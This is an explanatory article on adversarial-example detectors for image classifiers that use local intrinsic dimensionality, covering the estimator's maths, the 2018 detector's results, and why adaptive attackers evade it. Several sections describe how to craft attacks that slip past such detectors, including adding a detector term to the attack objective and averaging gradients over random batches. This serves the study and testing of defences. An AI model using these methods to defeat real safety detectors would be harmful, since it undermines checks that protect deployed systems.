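# Why adversarial-example detectors based on local intrinsic dimensionality fail against adaptive attackers, and what their multi-scale successors have shown

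## What does a dimension-based detector measure, and what counts as evading it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Someone can usually make such a network mislabel a picture by altering it in a deliberately chosen way, so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In an early demonstration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, gave to an image by adding a pattern too faint to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a similar network return any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

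One kind of defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that rejects pictures showing signs of tampering. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as such a sign. LID is the rate at which the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance from the picture. The detector did very well in the paper's own tests. Within weeks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that it missed adversarial examples made without any attempt to evade it. Later researchers revived the idea in a multi-scale form and reported near-perfect detection. The significance of those later results depends on what the score measures and what an attacker has to do to beat it.

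### Classifiers, activations and the budget

A neural network computes its answer in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds a second set of learned numbers, applies a non-linear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result on. The final scores, one for each class, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

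A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a picture. A layer with 256 outputs turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, which we can treat as a point in 256-dimensional space. Two pictures are close in that layer when the straight-line distance between their points is small. Dimension-based detectors use these distances, usually from several layers.

Adversarial examples are defined with a limit on how much the image may change, because without one an attacker could simply replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the most common measure, the L∞ norm, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. A usual budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some attacks instead keep the change small in the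 L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

The first defences tried to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, and most of them failed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attributes the turn to detection to that difficulty. With detection, a system that cannot recover the right label might still decline to answer. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for detection in models that match pictures with text, because training these models to resist attacks takes a great deal of computing and often reduces accuracy. LID is one of the four scores it uses.

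### From the volume of a ball to a score

Double the radius of a disc and its area grows fourfold. Double the radius of a ball in ordinary space and its volume grows eightfold. In a space of $m$ dimensions, two balls with the same centre and radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ have volumes in the ratio

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

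Someone who knew only the volumes and the radii could work out the dimension. A data set has no volume, but it has points to count. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$ under study, and let $F$ stand in for volume. Now widen the radius from $r$ to $(1+h)r$ and let $h$ shrink to zero. The same quotient of logarithms becomes

$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+h)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+h)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

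This is the percentage by which the number of neighbours grows when the radius grows by one per cent. If $F(r) = c\,r^m$, the formula gives exactly $m$. The LID of $x$ is the limit of this quantity as $r$ goes to zero, and for real data it is seldom a whole number.

The word "dimension" can mislead here, because LID depends only on how the distances from one point are distributed and can exceed the dimension of the space containing the points. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Chelly, Houle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the definition with three sets of points on a flat plane, whose LID at the centre is 1, 2 and 4. In each set, a disc around the centre holds about 120 points. Widening its radius by a factor of 1.4 should raise the count to roughly 168 in the first set, 235 in the second and 461 in the third.

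A detector does not know $F$. It has the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in some collection of clean images. Suppose that $F$ follows a power law $r^m$ out to the distance $r_k$. The probability density of finding a neighbour at distance $r$ is then $m\,r^{m-1}/r_k^m$, and the logarithm of the joint density of all $k$ distances is

$$k \ln m + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln r_i - k\,m \ln r_k.$$

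Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the value of $m$ that makes the observed distances most probable:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\frac{1}{A}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad A = \frac{\ln(r_1/r_k) + \ln(r_2/r_k) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}{k}.$$

This maximum-likelihood estimate is the negative inverse of the mean log ratio. The last term of the sum is always zero, since $r_k/r_k = 1$, but it still counts towards $k$. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) credits the maximum-likelihood approach to Levina and Bickel, who in 2004 modelled the number of points inside a growing ball as a random process. Ma and colleagues took their version from a 2015 paper by Amsaleg and colleagues, who derived it using the statistics of extreme values.

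Two small cases with $k = 4$ show how the estimate behaves.

| Distances to the four nearest neighbours | Logarithm of each distance divided by 4 | Mean | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3.5, 4 | −0.693, −0.288, −0.134, 0 | −0.2786 | 3.6 |
| 3.5, 3.7, 3.9, 4 | −0.134, −0.078, −0.025, 0 | −0.0592 | 16.9 |

The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both rows. In the second row the other three are also close to that distance, and the estimate is more than four times as high. This follows from how volume is distributed in a ball. In one dimension, half of a ball's volume lies within half its radius. In ten dimensions only one part in 1,024 does, so evenly scattered points nearly all lie close to the outer edge. The estimator therefore gives a high LID when the neighbours' distances bunch near the largest one. When all $k$ distances are equal, the mean is zero and the estimate is undefined.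 Chelly and colleagues handle that case by adding neighbours until at least two distances differ.

The LID estimate does not depend on scale. Multiplying every distance in the first row by ten leaves it at 3.6, so a point far from all clean data can have the same score as a point surrounded by clean data. LID therefore differs from measures of how crowded a region is. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points that have the same kernel density (a smoothed count of nearby points) and the same mean distance to their 50 neighbours, but estimated LIDs of 4.36 and 1.53. The estimate is also sensitive to a single close neighbour. If the nearest distance in the second row fell from 3.5 to 1 and the other three stayed the same, the LID would drop from 16.9 to about 2.7.

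### Why researchers expected adversarial examples to score high

Ma and colleagues started from a common view of natural data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but almost all such lists look like static. Natural images occupy a far thinner set, which can be imagined as a curved sheet, or manifold, with many fewer dimensions than the space around it. A clean image lies on such a sheet, so its LID should be close to the sheet's dimension.

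There are two reasons to expect an adversarial image to have a high LID. First, an attacker can usually change every pixel independently, and nothing keeps those changes within the sheet, so the altered image very likely ends up slightly off it, where images can vary in many more directions. Second, its neighbours should come from several sheets. Some come from the original sheet, which is still close, but Ma and colleagues argue that if nearly all of them did, the network would probably not have mislabelled the image. Together, neighbours from several sheets should span more dimensions than any one sheet has.

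The argument depends mostly on the second reason, because a detector measures distances only to clean images and so cannot directly measure the region that adversarial examples occupy. Also, if the altered image is off the manifold, no clean data lie within some small distance of it, so $F$ is zero there and the limit that defines its LID does not exist. The detector can still compute an estimate at the distance of the nearest clean images, which is high if those images are all at similar distances from the altered one. Neighbours from several sheets may well be at similar distances, but the definition of an adversarial example does not guarantee it. Ma and colleagues state their argument as an expectation, and *GradID* (2025) still describes the rise in local dimension as a common hypothesis.

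### The basic attacks

Nearly all attacks use the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$, where $L$ is the loss, a measure of error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any pixel that has moved by more than ε back within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points, found that it reached similar losses each time, and conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

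DeepFool looks for a small change to the input, measured by the L2 norm. It approximates the boundaries between classes as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also seeks a small change, but lets the attacker choose how firmly the network should err. For a target class $t$ and logits $Z$, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

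where the constant $c$ balances the size of the change against its effect. The confidence parameter κ sets the margin. At κ = 0 the attacker gains nothing by pushing the target's logit beyond that of its nearest rival. At κ = 20 the pressure continues until the gap reaches 20. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, a misclassification at κ = 0 is fragile, and a further slight change to the image may undo it. Carlini and Wagner call the results low-confidence and high-confidence adversarial examples. In their 2016 paper they left κ at zero for the main attacks and used high-confidence examples for a different purpose, fooling a second network that the attacker had not worked on.

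The attacks therefore stop in different places. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 in effect does the same, while projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss until its steps run out. An image just past the boundary between two classes and an image deep inside the wrong class are both adversarial examples, but they may have different kinds of neighbours.

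### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker targets only the classifier, either because it doesn't know about the detector or because it ignores it. This is the weakest opponent a detector can face, and Carlini and Wagner hold that any detector should pass this test easily. Passing shows that the detector can recognise the by-products of existing attacks, but not whether it would catch an attacker who tries to avoid leaving them.

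An adaptive attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues hold that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack. The attacker usually adds a term to the attack's objective that falls as the detector scores the input as more natural, then minimises the combined objective.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another, typically because they lack direct access to the target. This works because different networks often make the same mistakes, though it tends to be weaker than a direct attack. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness kept 46% accuracy against their strongest direct attack and more than 64% against transferred ones.

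A transfer attack is defined by the attacker's access, so a transfer attacker may be oblivious or adaptive. Carlini and Wagner ran an adaptive transfer attack against a detector based on kernel density. The defender used 95% of the training images, and the attacker used the remaining 5% to build a private copy of the detector. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, images that evaded the copy also evaded the original, with no extra distortion.

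A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure, because the fault may lie with the attack. The defence's designers have to show that no attack works, since a single working one is enough to break it. The same paper describes a detector that ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged inputs whose labels varied between runs. The detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to an objective that gradient descent handled badly, rewrote it, and fooled the same detector 98% of the time.

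### Counting evasions

To evade a defended classifier, an attacker needs a single image that stays within the perturbation budget, receives a wrong label and passes the detector. Fooling the classifier can conflict with passing the detector, because changes that lower the detector's score may also restore the correct label. Separate success rates for the two do not measure how often the same image did both.

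A detector usually outputs a score, and the system rejects images that score above a chosen threshold. An adversarial example that scores below the threshold is a false negative, or miss, and a clean image that scores above it is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Most inputs are clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can affect many images. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million clean images a day would wrongly reject 10,000 of them.

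Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC. This is the area under the curve that plots the share of adversarial examples caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many adversarial examples. If every adversarial example scores above 95% of clean images and below the other 5%, the AUC is 95%. But limiting false alarms to 1% of clean images requires a threshold above all the adversarial scores, so the detector catches none of them. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used LID to detect attacks on two models, each with its own data set, and obtained AUCs of 96.63% and 96.55%. With the threshold set to catch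 95% of adversarial examples, the first detector wrongly flagged 15.65% of clean inputs and the second 25.63%.

The AUC also averages over whichever adversarial examples the evaluators included. It can therefore be high even if the detector misses many examples at one value of κ, and an attacker who discovers that value can use it every time.

Plain accuracy has similar faults. Carlini and Wagner observe that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if its only errors are missed adversarial examples, but useless if it rejects many clean images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found that two detectors trained on adversarial examples could catch 70% of them only by also flagging 40% of clean images. They recommend that designers report at least the share of adversarial examples caught when 1% of clean images are flagged.

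## How did the 2018 LID detector work, and why did it look hard to evade?

Ma and colleagues estimated LID separately in every layer of the network. They trained a second, much smaller classifier to combine these values into one score, rather than choosing a cut-off for LID by hand. Training that classifier requires both tampered and untampered images, so anyone building the detector must first attack the network it will protect.

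### Building the detector

The builder needs a network that has finished training and a supply of images known to be free of tampering. The procedure takes the images 100 at a time and repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Attack the network with every image in the batch, which gives 100 adversarial versions.
2. Make a noisy version of every image by adding random changes of the same overall size as the attack's changes to that image.
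3. Feed all 300 images to the network and record their activations in each layer.
4. For each image and each layer, find the k clean images in the batch whose activations lie nearest (a clean image does not count as its own neighbour) and compute the LID estimate from the k distances.
5. Label the adversarial images as positive, and both the clean and the noisy images as negative.

The detector represents each image as a list of LID values, one per layer. Ma and colleagues counted each operation inside the network as a layer, so their 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 gave 26 values per image, the first computed from the raw pixels and the last from the softmax probabilities.

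The second classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each LID value by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the image is adversarial:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(b + w_0\,\mathrm{LID}_0 + w_1\,\mathrm{LID}_1 + \dots + w_{25}\,\mathrm{LID}_{25})\big)}.$$

Training adjusts $b$ and the weights until $p$ is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. The weights can be negative, so if the adversarial images in the training data have unusually low LID in some layer, the regression can learn that low LID there raises $p$. Good detection therefore shows that the LID values of the two groups differ, but not that adversarial examples have higher LID.

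To score a new image, the detector compares it with a batch of 100 clean images in the same way and applies the learned weights. Using a batch instead of the whole training set takes much less computation but makes the estimates rougher.

The noisy images come from a detection method that Reuben Feinman and colleagues introduced in 2017. An image classifier should cope with ordinary random noise, so a detector that rejected every noisy image would be a nuisance. The noisy images also serve as a control, because their changes are the same size as those in the adversarial images but in random directions rather than chosen ones. Without them among the negatives, the regression could do well by detecting any alteration.

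Ma and colleagues matched the noise to the attack. For most attacks, they added Gaussian noise to the pixel values. For the one attack that changes a limited number of pixels, they picked the same number of pixels at random and set each to its minimum or maximum. They tested the detector on equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images, so their AUCs measure how often an adversarial image scores higher than a random one from the combined clean and noisy images. Including the noisy images probably made little difference to the main result, because when they plotted LID in the softmax layer for 100 CIFAR-10 images, the values for the clean and noisy versions almost overlapped.

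### Tests against five attacks

Ma and colleagues trained one small convolutional network each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from photographs. The networks had 5, 12 and 6 layers, respectively, and correctly labelled 99.29%, 84.56% and 92.18% of unaltered test images. After discarding the images that a network got wrong, the researchers used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it.

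The number of nearest neighbours, k, was chosen by trying values from 10 to 100 within the detector's training data and keeping the one with the best AUC averaged over all the attacks. This gave 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN, so the neighbours make up a fifth or more of the batch.

The first of the five attacks was the fast gradient method, which takes a single step. BIM-a and BIM-b repeat that step, but BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-b always takes 50 steps. JSMA changes pixels two at a time, picking the most effective pair each time. The last was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Ma and colleagues called the optimisation-based attack and considered the most effective then known.

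They compared LID with two older scores. Kernel density measures how closely an image's activations resemble those of known images from one class. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the network's output varies when random parts of the network are switched off, here over 50 runs. The table gives AUCs in per cent for LID and for a detector that combined the two older scores.

| Data set | Score | Fast gradient | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
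|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density and uncertainty | 82.43 | 99.20 | 98.81 | 90.12 | 95.35 |
| MNIST | LID | 96.89 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 92.24 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and uncertainty | 70.40 | 81.33 | 98.90 | 88.91 | 93.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
| SVHN | Density and uncertainty | 86.86 | 83.63 | 99.52 | 93.19 | 90.66 |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 95.07 | 97.60 |

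LID came out ahead in all 15 comparisons. Its lead was 11 to 14 points on the fast gradient method but about one point or less on BIM-b, although Ma and colleagues describe the margins as large throughout. The comparison also favoured LID because its detector had a value from every layer, whereas kernel density, as Ma and colleagues defined it in their conference talk, uses only the network's final hidden layer. Some of LID's lead may come from the extra layers and not from LID being the better statistic.

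The most persuasive result was for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored an adversarial image higher than a clean or noisy one in almost 99 of every 100 pairs. It did worse on the same data against the fast gradient method, a much cruder attack. Its AUC there was 82.38%, which means it ranked more than one pair in six in the wrong order.

The size of the change does not explain this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed images by an average of 0.37 in the L2 norm, compared with 0.48 for BIM-a and 2.74 for the fast gradient method, yet it was the easiest of the three to detect. When an attack stops seems to matter more. BIM-a and BIM-b use the same method, but BIM-a stops at the first wrong label and BIM-b continues. The detector's AUC was 82.51% on BIM-a and 99.78% on BIM-b. Athalye and colleagues soon fooled the detector with high-confidence examples,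 so pushing an image deeper into the wrong class does not always make it easier to catch, even though these two results might suggest it does.

All these figures describe oblivious attacks, and in each case the detector had trained on examples of the same attack that it then faced.

### Which layers carried the signal

Ma and colleagues also tested how well the LID of each layer, used alone, detected the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. The convolutional layers, 1 to 17, were almost no use. The AUC rose above chance only in the fully connected layers, 18 to 24, and the separation was clearest in layer 25, the softmax output. They suggest that these last layers are more sensitive to adversarial changes than the convolutional ones.

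This does not fit well with the first half of the argument for expecting high LID, that an attacker who changes pixels independently leaves the sheet of natural images. LID computed from the pixels could not distinguish adversarial images from the others. On CIFAR-10, the softmax layer has only ten outputs, which are class probabilities that add up to one. A high LID there reflects how the network's output for one image compares with its outputs for the rest of the batch. The neighbours may still come from several classes, as the second half of the argument requires, but the strongest evidence has little to do with the dimension of natural images.

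### Attacks the detector had not seen

A defender cannot know which attack to expect, so Ma and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one attack could detect others. They trained a CIFAR-10 detector on fast gradient examples alone and tested it on all five attacks. The AUC for the Carlini-Wagner attack was 93.32%, down from 98.94% for a detector trained on that attack. For BIM-b it fell from 99.78% to 91.61% and for JSMA from 95.87% to 89.93%, while for BIM-a it hardly changed. They concluded that the regions reached by different attacks have similar dimensional properties.

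The losses are larger than they look, since the share of pairs ranked wrongly for the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from about 1% to nearly 7%. Ma and colleagues also rescaled the data from each new attack to fit the training data. If that rescaling relied on a whole set of examples from the new attack, a detector that received images one by one in practice could not do the same.

A detector based on Bayesian uncertainty failed the same test. When trained on the fast gradient method and tested on BIM-b, it had an AUC of 2.65%, far worse than guessing, although it had reached 97.32% when trained on BIM-b itself. The two figures add up to almost 100% because the detector has a single input, and training on the other attack reversed how it used that input. Most attacks make the network's output less stable when random parts of the network are switched off, so a detector trained on fast gradient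 examples learns to flag unstable outputs. But 50 steps of BIM-b probably push an image so far past the boundary between classes that the network's wrong answer is more stable than its right answers on ordinary images. Ma and colleagues gave this explanation, and they did not report a similar reversal for LID.

In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) reported much weaker results for LID in a comparable test. They proposed a rival detector, built on a modified network that compares parts of an image with a stored collection of prototype images (a "bag of visual words"). Their metric, AUROC, is another name for AUC, so the figures are on the same scale. The networks differ, though, because Nakka and Salzmann added the prototype layer to the base architecture that Ma and colleagues had used. Their fast gradient figure matches their results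 for attacks aimed at this modified network. The table shows LID's AUC on CIFAR-10 in both studies.

| Study | Detector trained on | Fast gradient | BIM-a | BIM-b | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The attack it faced | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 98.94 |
| Ma and colleagues | Fast gradient only | 82.38 | 82.30 | 91.61 | 93.32 |
| Nakka and Salzmann | The attack it faced | 89.26 | 85.02 | 82.79 | 93.17 |
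| Nakka and Salzmann | Fast gradient only | 89.26 | 66.55 | 68.33 | 66.05 |

On the modified network, an LID detector trained on the fast gradient method lost 27 points against the Carlini-Wagner attack. This was LID's best result, since Nakka and Salzmann reported results for the training attack that transferred best to the other attacks.

A faulty version of the LID detector probably doesn't explain this. When Nakka and Salzmann attacked the unmodified network and trained the detector on each attack in turn, they obtained AUCs of 87.92%, 81.77%, 99.91% and 97.56%, close to the original figures. Their work weakens the general conclusion that Ma and colleagues drew from one network and one data set, because adding a prototype layer removed most of the similarity between attacks. It does not contradict the original test, since they gave no cross-attack results for the unmodified network.

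### The authors' own adaptive attack

By 2018 good results against oblivious attacks no longer impressed specialists. Carlini and Wagner had broken the kernel density detector the year before by adding a density term to their attack's objective. Ma and colleagues applied the same recipe to LID, giving the attacker full knowledge of the network and minimising

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big).$$

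The first term keeps the altered image $x'$ close to the original $x$. The term $\ell(x')$ falls as the network moves towards the wrong answer, and the last term falls as LID falls. LID was computed from the logits because the Carlini-Wagner attack already uses them to guide its changes.

The constant α sets the weight of two terms, one for fooling the network and one for lowering LID, relative to distortion. A binary search chose α from values between 0.001 and 1,000,000. Because α multiplies both terms, the search could not change their weights relative to each other.

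Ma and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 clean images from each data set, against two versions of the detector. One version used only the LID of the logits, which the attack was trying to lower. The attack failed against this version on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. The other version used LID from every layer, and the attack failed on every image.

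These figures were much of the reason the detector looked secure. The attacker knew the defence, had no fixed perturbation budget, and used a method that had worked against a kernel-density detector. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection any harder. In their talk, they went further and presented the result as a sign that adversarial examples with low LID are difficult to produce deliberately.

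The experiment alone cannot show that no image both fools the network and has low LID, because the attack would also fail if such images existed but gradient descent did not find them. Athalye and colleagues later attributed the failure to gradient descent, which did little to lower the LID term.

The all-layer detector scored 100% against an attack that, according to the paper, lowered LID in only one layer. On CIFAR-10, the attack therefore targeted only one of the detector's 26 inputs. Ma and colleagues' slides label the same result "low LID at all layers", which suggests a broader attack. If the paper's description is right, the 100% score is little evidence that the detector would withstand an attacker who targets every layer.

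### What the authors proposed LID for

The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected Ma and colleagues' paper on LID for an oral presentation in 2018. The paper described LID as a way to characterise the regions in which adversarial examples lie, and used detection to show that this characterisation was informative. Its stated aim was to understand these regions better, which might then suggest both defences and more efficient attacks. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues privately that they did not intend the detector as a defence. Athalye and colleagues reported this but tested the detector anyway, reasoning that readers would wonder whether it could serve as one.

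Readers had reason to see the detector as a defence, because Ma and colleagues listed its robustness to the Carlini-Wagner attack among their contributions and ended the abstract by saying that their analysis motivated new directions for defence. Evasion would matter even if they aimed only to characterise adversarial regions, because adversarial examples with ordinary LID are counterexamples to the claim that these regions generally have high LID. Athalye and colleagues made this point when they asked whether a large LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

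Ma and colleagues responded on the last slide of their talk. They repeated that they were not proposing a perfect detector and reported new CIFAR-10 experiments on networks trained with batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's outputs within a steady range. On these networks, LID detected Carlini-Wagner examples almost as well with κ at 40 (AUC 98.45%) as with κ at zero (98.75%). They inferred that LID is more robust in networks regularised this way. But retraining the network changes the activations from which the detector computes its distances, so these results do not show that the original detector could catch the examples that had fooled it.

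## What does a random batch of 100 images let the detector measure?

LID is defined for a vanishingly small neighbourhood around one point, but the 2018 detector estimates it from the nearest 20 or 30 of only 100 random images. The estimates are therefore noisy, and the neighbourhood is very wide.

### Why the detector uses a batch

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Comparing one new image with all of them in 26 layers would take 1.3 million distance calculations, whereas comparing it with a batch of 100 takes 2,600. Indexes can speed up the search for neighbours, but Ma and colleagues point out that indexes become inefficient when the data have too many dimensions. Houle, Oria and Xu (2026) write in *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Evolving Deep Representations* that other work on networks also usually uses batches to limit this computation.

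The estimator treats the distances from an image to other images as independent draws from one distribution. Distances to a random batch are also draws from that distribution, so Ma and colleagues reasoned that the same formula applies, provided the batch is large enough for the nearest neighbours to stay close to the image. They judged a batch of 100 by the detector's performance, which does not establish that this condition held.

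### How noisy the estimate is

Suppose that the distances follow the power law $r^m$ exactly. For a neighbour picked at random from those inside the distance $r_k$, the quantity $\ln(r_k/r)$ has an exponential distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation of $1/m$. Averaging $k$ such values leaves a standard deviation of $1/(m\sqrt{k})$, a fraction $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the mean. Inverting the average to get LID keeps the relative error about the same, so

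$$\mathrm{SD}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}\big) \approx \frac{\mathrm{LID}}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The standard error of the LID estimate is 22% of the true value with 20 neighbours and 18% with 30. With 20 neighbours, an image whose true LID is 10 gets an estimate between 7.8 and 12.2 only about two times in three. Reducing the error to 5% would take 400 neighbours, four times as many images as the batch contains. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* that dimension estimators generally need neighbourhoods of hundreds of points to converge.

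The error also grows with LID itself. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, give the same formula as a variance and conclude that the detector will have most trouble telling clean images with unusually high LID from adversarial images, because it estimates their LID with the largest error.

Suppose every clean image has a true LID of 10 in some layer, every adversarial image has a true LID of 15, and the power law holds. With 20 neighbours, this noise limits the layer's AUC to about 89%, and a threshold that flags 1% of clean images catches only about 22% of adversarial ones. With 100 neighbours, the AUC is above 99%, and a threshold that flags 1% of clean images catches about 95% of adversarial ones.

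Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but argued that the benefit of training the detector outweighs this. They are partly right, because the regression combines many layers and some of the errors cancel. If the errors in 26 layers were independent, averaging would shrink them about fivefold. The errors probably aren't independent, since every layer uses the same 100 images, and two images that are close in one layer are often close in the next. Training also can't correct the estimate when the neighbours are too far away for it to reflect the image's immediate surroundings.

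### Twenty neighbours from ten classes

The 20th nearest of 100 random images is about as far away as the 10,000th nearest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, because in both cases a fifth of the images are at least that close. Each class has only 5,000 training images, so the detector's "local" neighbourhood covers as many images as two classes.

A random batch of 100 images from ten equally common classes holds about ten of each class, so at least half of a clean image's 20 neighbours normally come from other classes. The chance that the batch holds 20 or more other images of its class is roughly one in 500.

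Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have high LID because only they would have neighbours from several sheets of natural images. But if each class has its own sheet, both adversarial and natural images have neighbours from several sheets in a batch of 100. Any difference in their scores must then come from the distances to those neighbours.

In the later layers of a trained network, images of the same class tend to form clusters. If a clean image in such a layer has 9 neighbours of its own class at distance 1 and 11 from other classes at distance 5, the formula gives an LID of 1.4. An image between two clusters might have 10 neighbours at distance 3 and 10 at distance 4, which gives an LID of 7.0. The score depends on how much closer the image is to one cluster than to the others, and neither calculation uses the number of dimensions inside each cluster.

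This suggests that in these layers the detector mostly measures an image's position among the classes. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Ma and colleagues did not report which classes the neighbours came from. It fits their finding that LID separated adversarial from clean images only in the last layers, where the network has mostly separated the classes. It explains less about earlier layers, where the classes overlap more, although the neighbourhood is just as wide.

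One result from Lorenz and colleagues suggests that position among the classes is not the only signal. They built multiLID, a later detector that takes each neighbour's log ratio as a separate input instead of averaging the ratios. They tested it on one attack with different numbers of neighbours and concluded that three would be enough for high accuracy (their appendix says ten). Three neighbours can easily all belong to one class, so multiLID seems to work without neighbours from several classes. But this was a different detector on a different network, so the result does not show what the averaged LID measured with 20 neighbours.

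Lorenz and colleagues also argued that the averaged score discards information that could separate clean from adversarial images, because summing over neighbours in a random batch mixes the growth rate close to the image with growth rates much farther away. In their plots for CIFAR-10, clean images and images attacked with the fast gradient method differed most in the log ratios of the nearest neighbours.

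Few studies have directly measured how the batch affects LID. Houle, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, and colleagues tracked average LID while a network learned CIFAR-10 and compared batch estimates with a reference value they call a "pseudo ground truth". They describe batch estimates as having poor locality. Their remedy stores the distances from an image to the batches of several recent training rounds and looks for neighbours in the combined pool. On both CIFAR-10 and synthetic data, it came closer to the reference than single batches did. This supports the view that a batch estimate differs from what a fuller search would give, but the comparison covers averages over training images, not the gap between clean and adversarial ones.

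### What larger batches changed

Ma and colleagues repeated their test on the Carlini-Wagner attack with batches of 1,000 images, and the best AUC on each data set rose. They took this as a sign that better estimates would improve detection.

Their test reduced the noise but kept the neighbourhood the same size relative to the batch. They set k between 10% and 90% of the batch, so the smallest neighbourhood in the larger batch of 1,000 had 100 images. That lowers the standard deviation from 22% of the value to 10% or less. But the larger batch holds only about 100 images of each class, so even the smallest neighbourhood was as large as a whole class. The improvement shows that noise was hurting detection, but not whether the detector would do better with a narrower neighbourhood, such as 20 images out of 1,000. It might do worse if the useful signal is an image's position among the classes.

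### Does the random draw protect the defender?

An attacker cannot know which 100 images the detector will draw. An image tuned to look ordinary next to one batch might look suspicious next to another, so the randomness seems to help the defender.

The attacker does know how the batches are drawn, however. Athalye and colleagues assume exactly this when they test randomised defences: the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not their outcome. The standard response is expectation over transformation, which means optimising the average result over many possible draws instead of the result for one. If $s(x', B)$ is the detector's score for the altered image $x'$ with batch $B$, the attacker uses

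$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_B\big[s(x',B)\big] = \mathbb{E}_B\big[\nabla_{x'}\,s(x',B)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}\,s(x',B_j).$$

At each step the attacker draws $n$ fresh batches, computes the gradient for each, and moves the image along the average gradient. An image that scores low on average across these batches should also score low with most batches the defender might draw.

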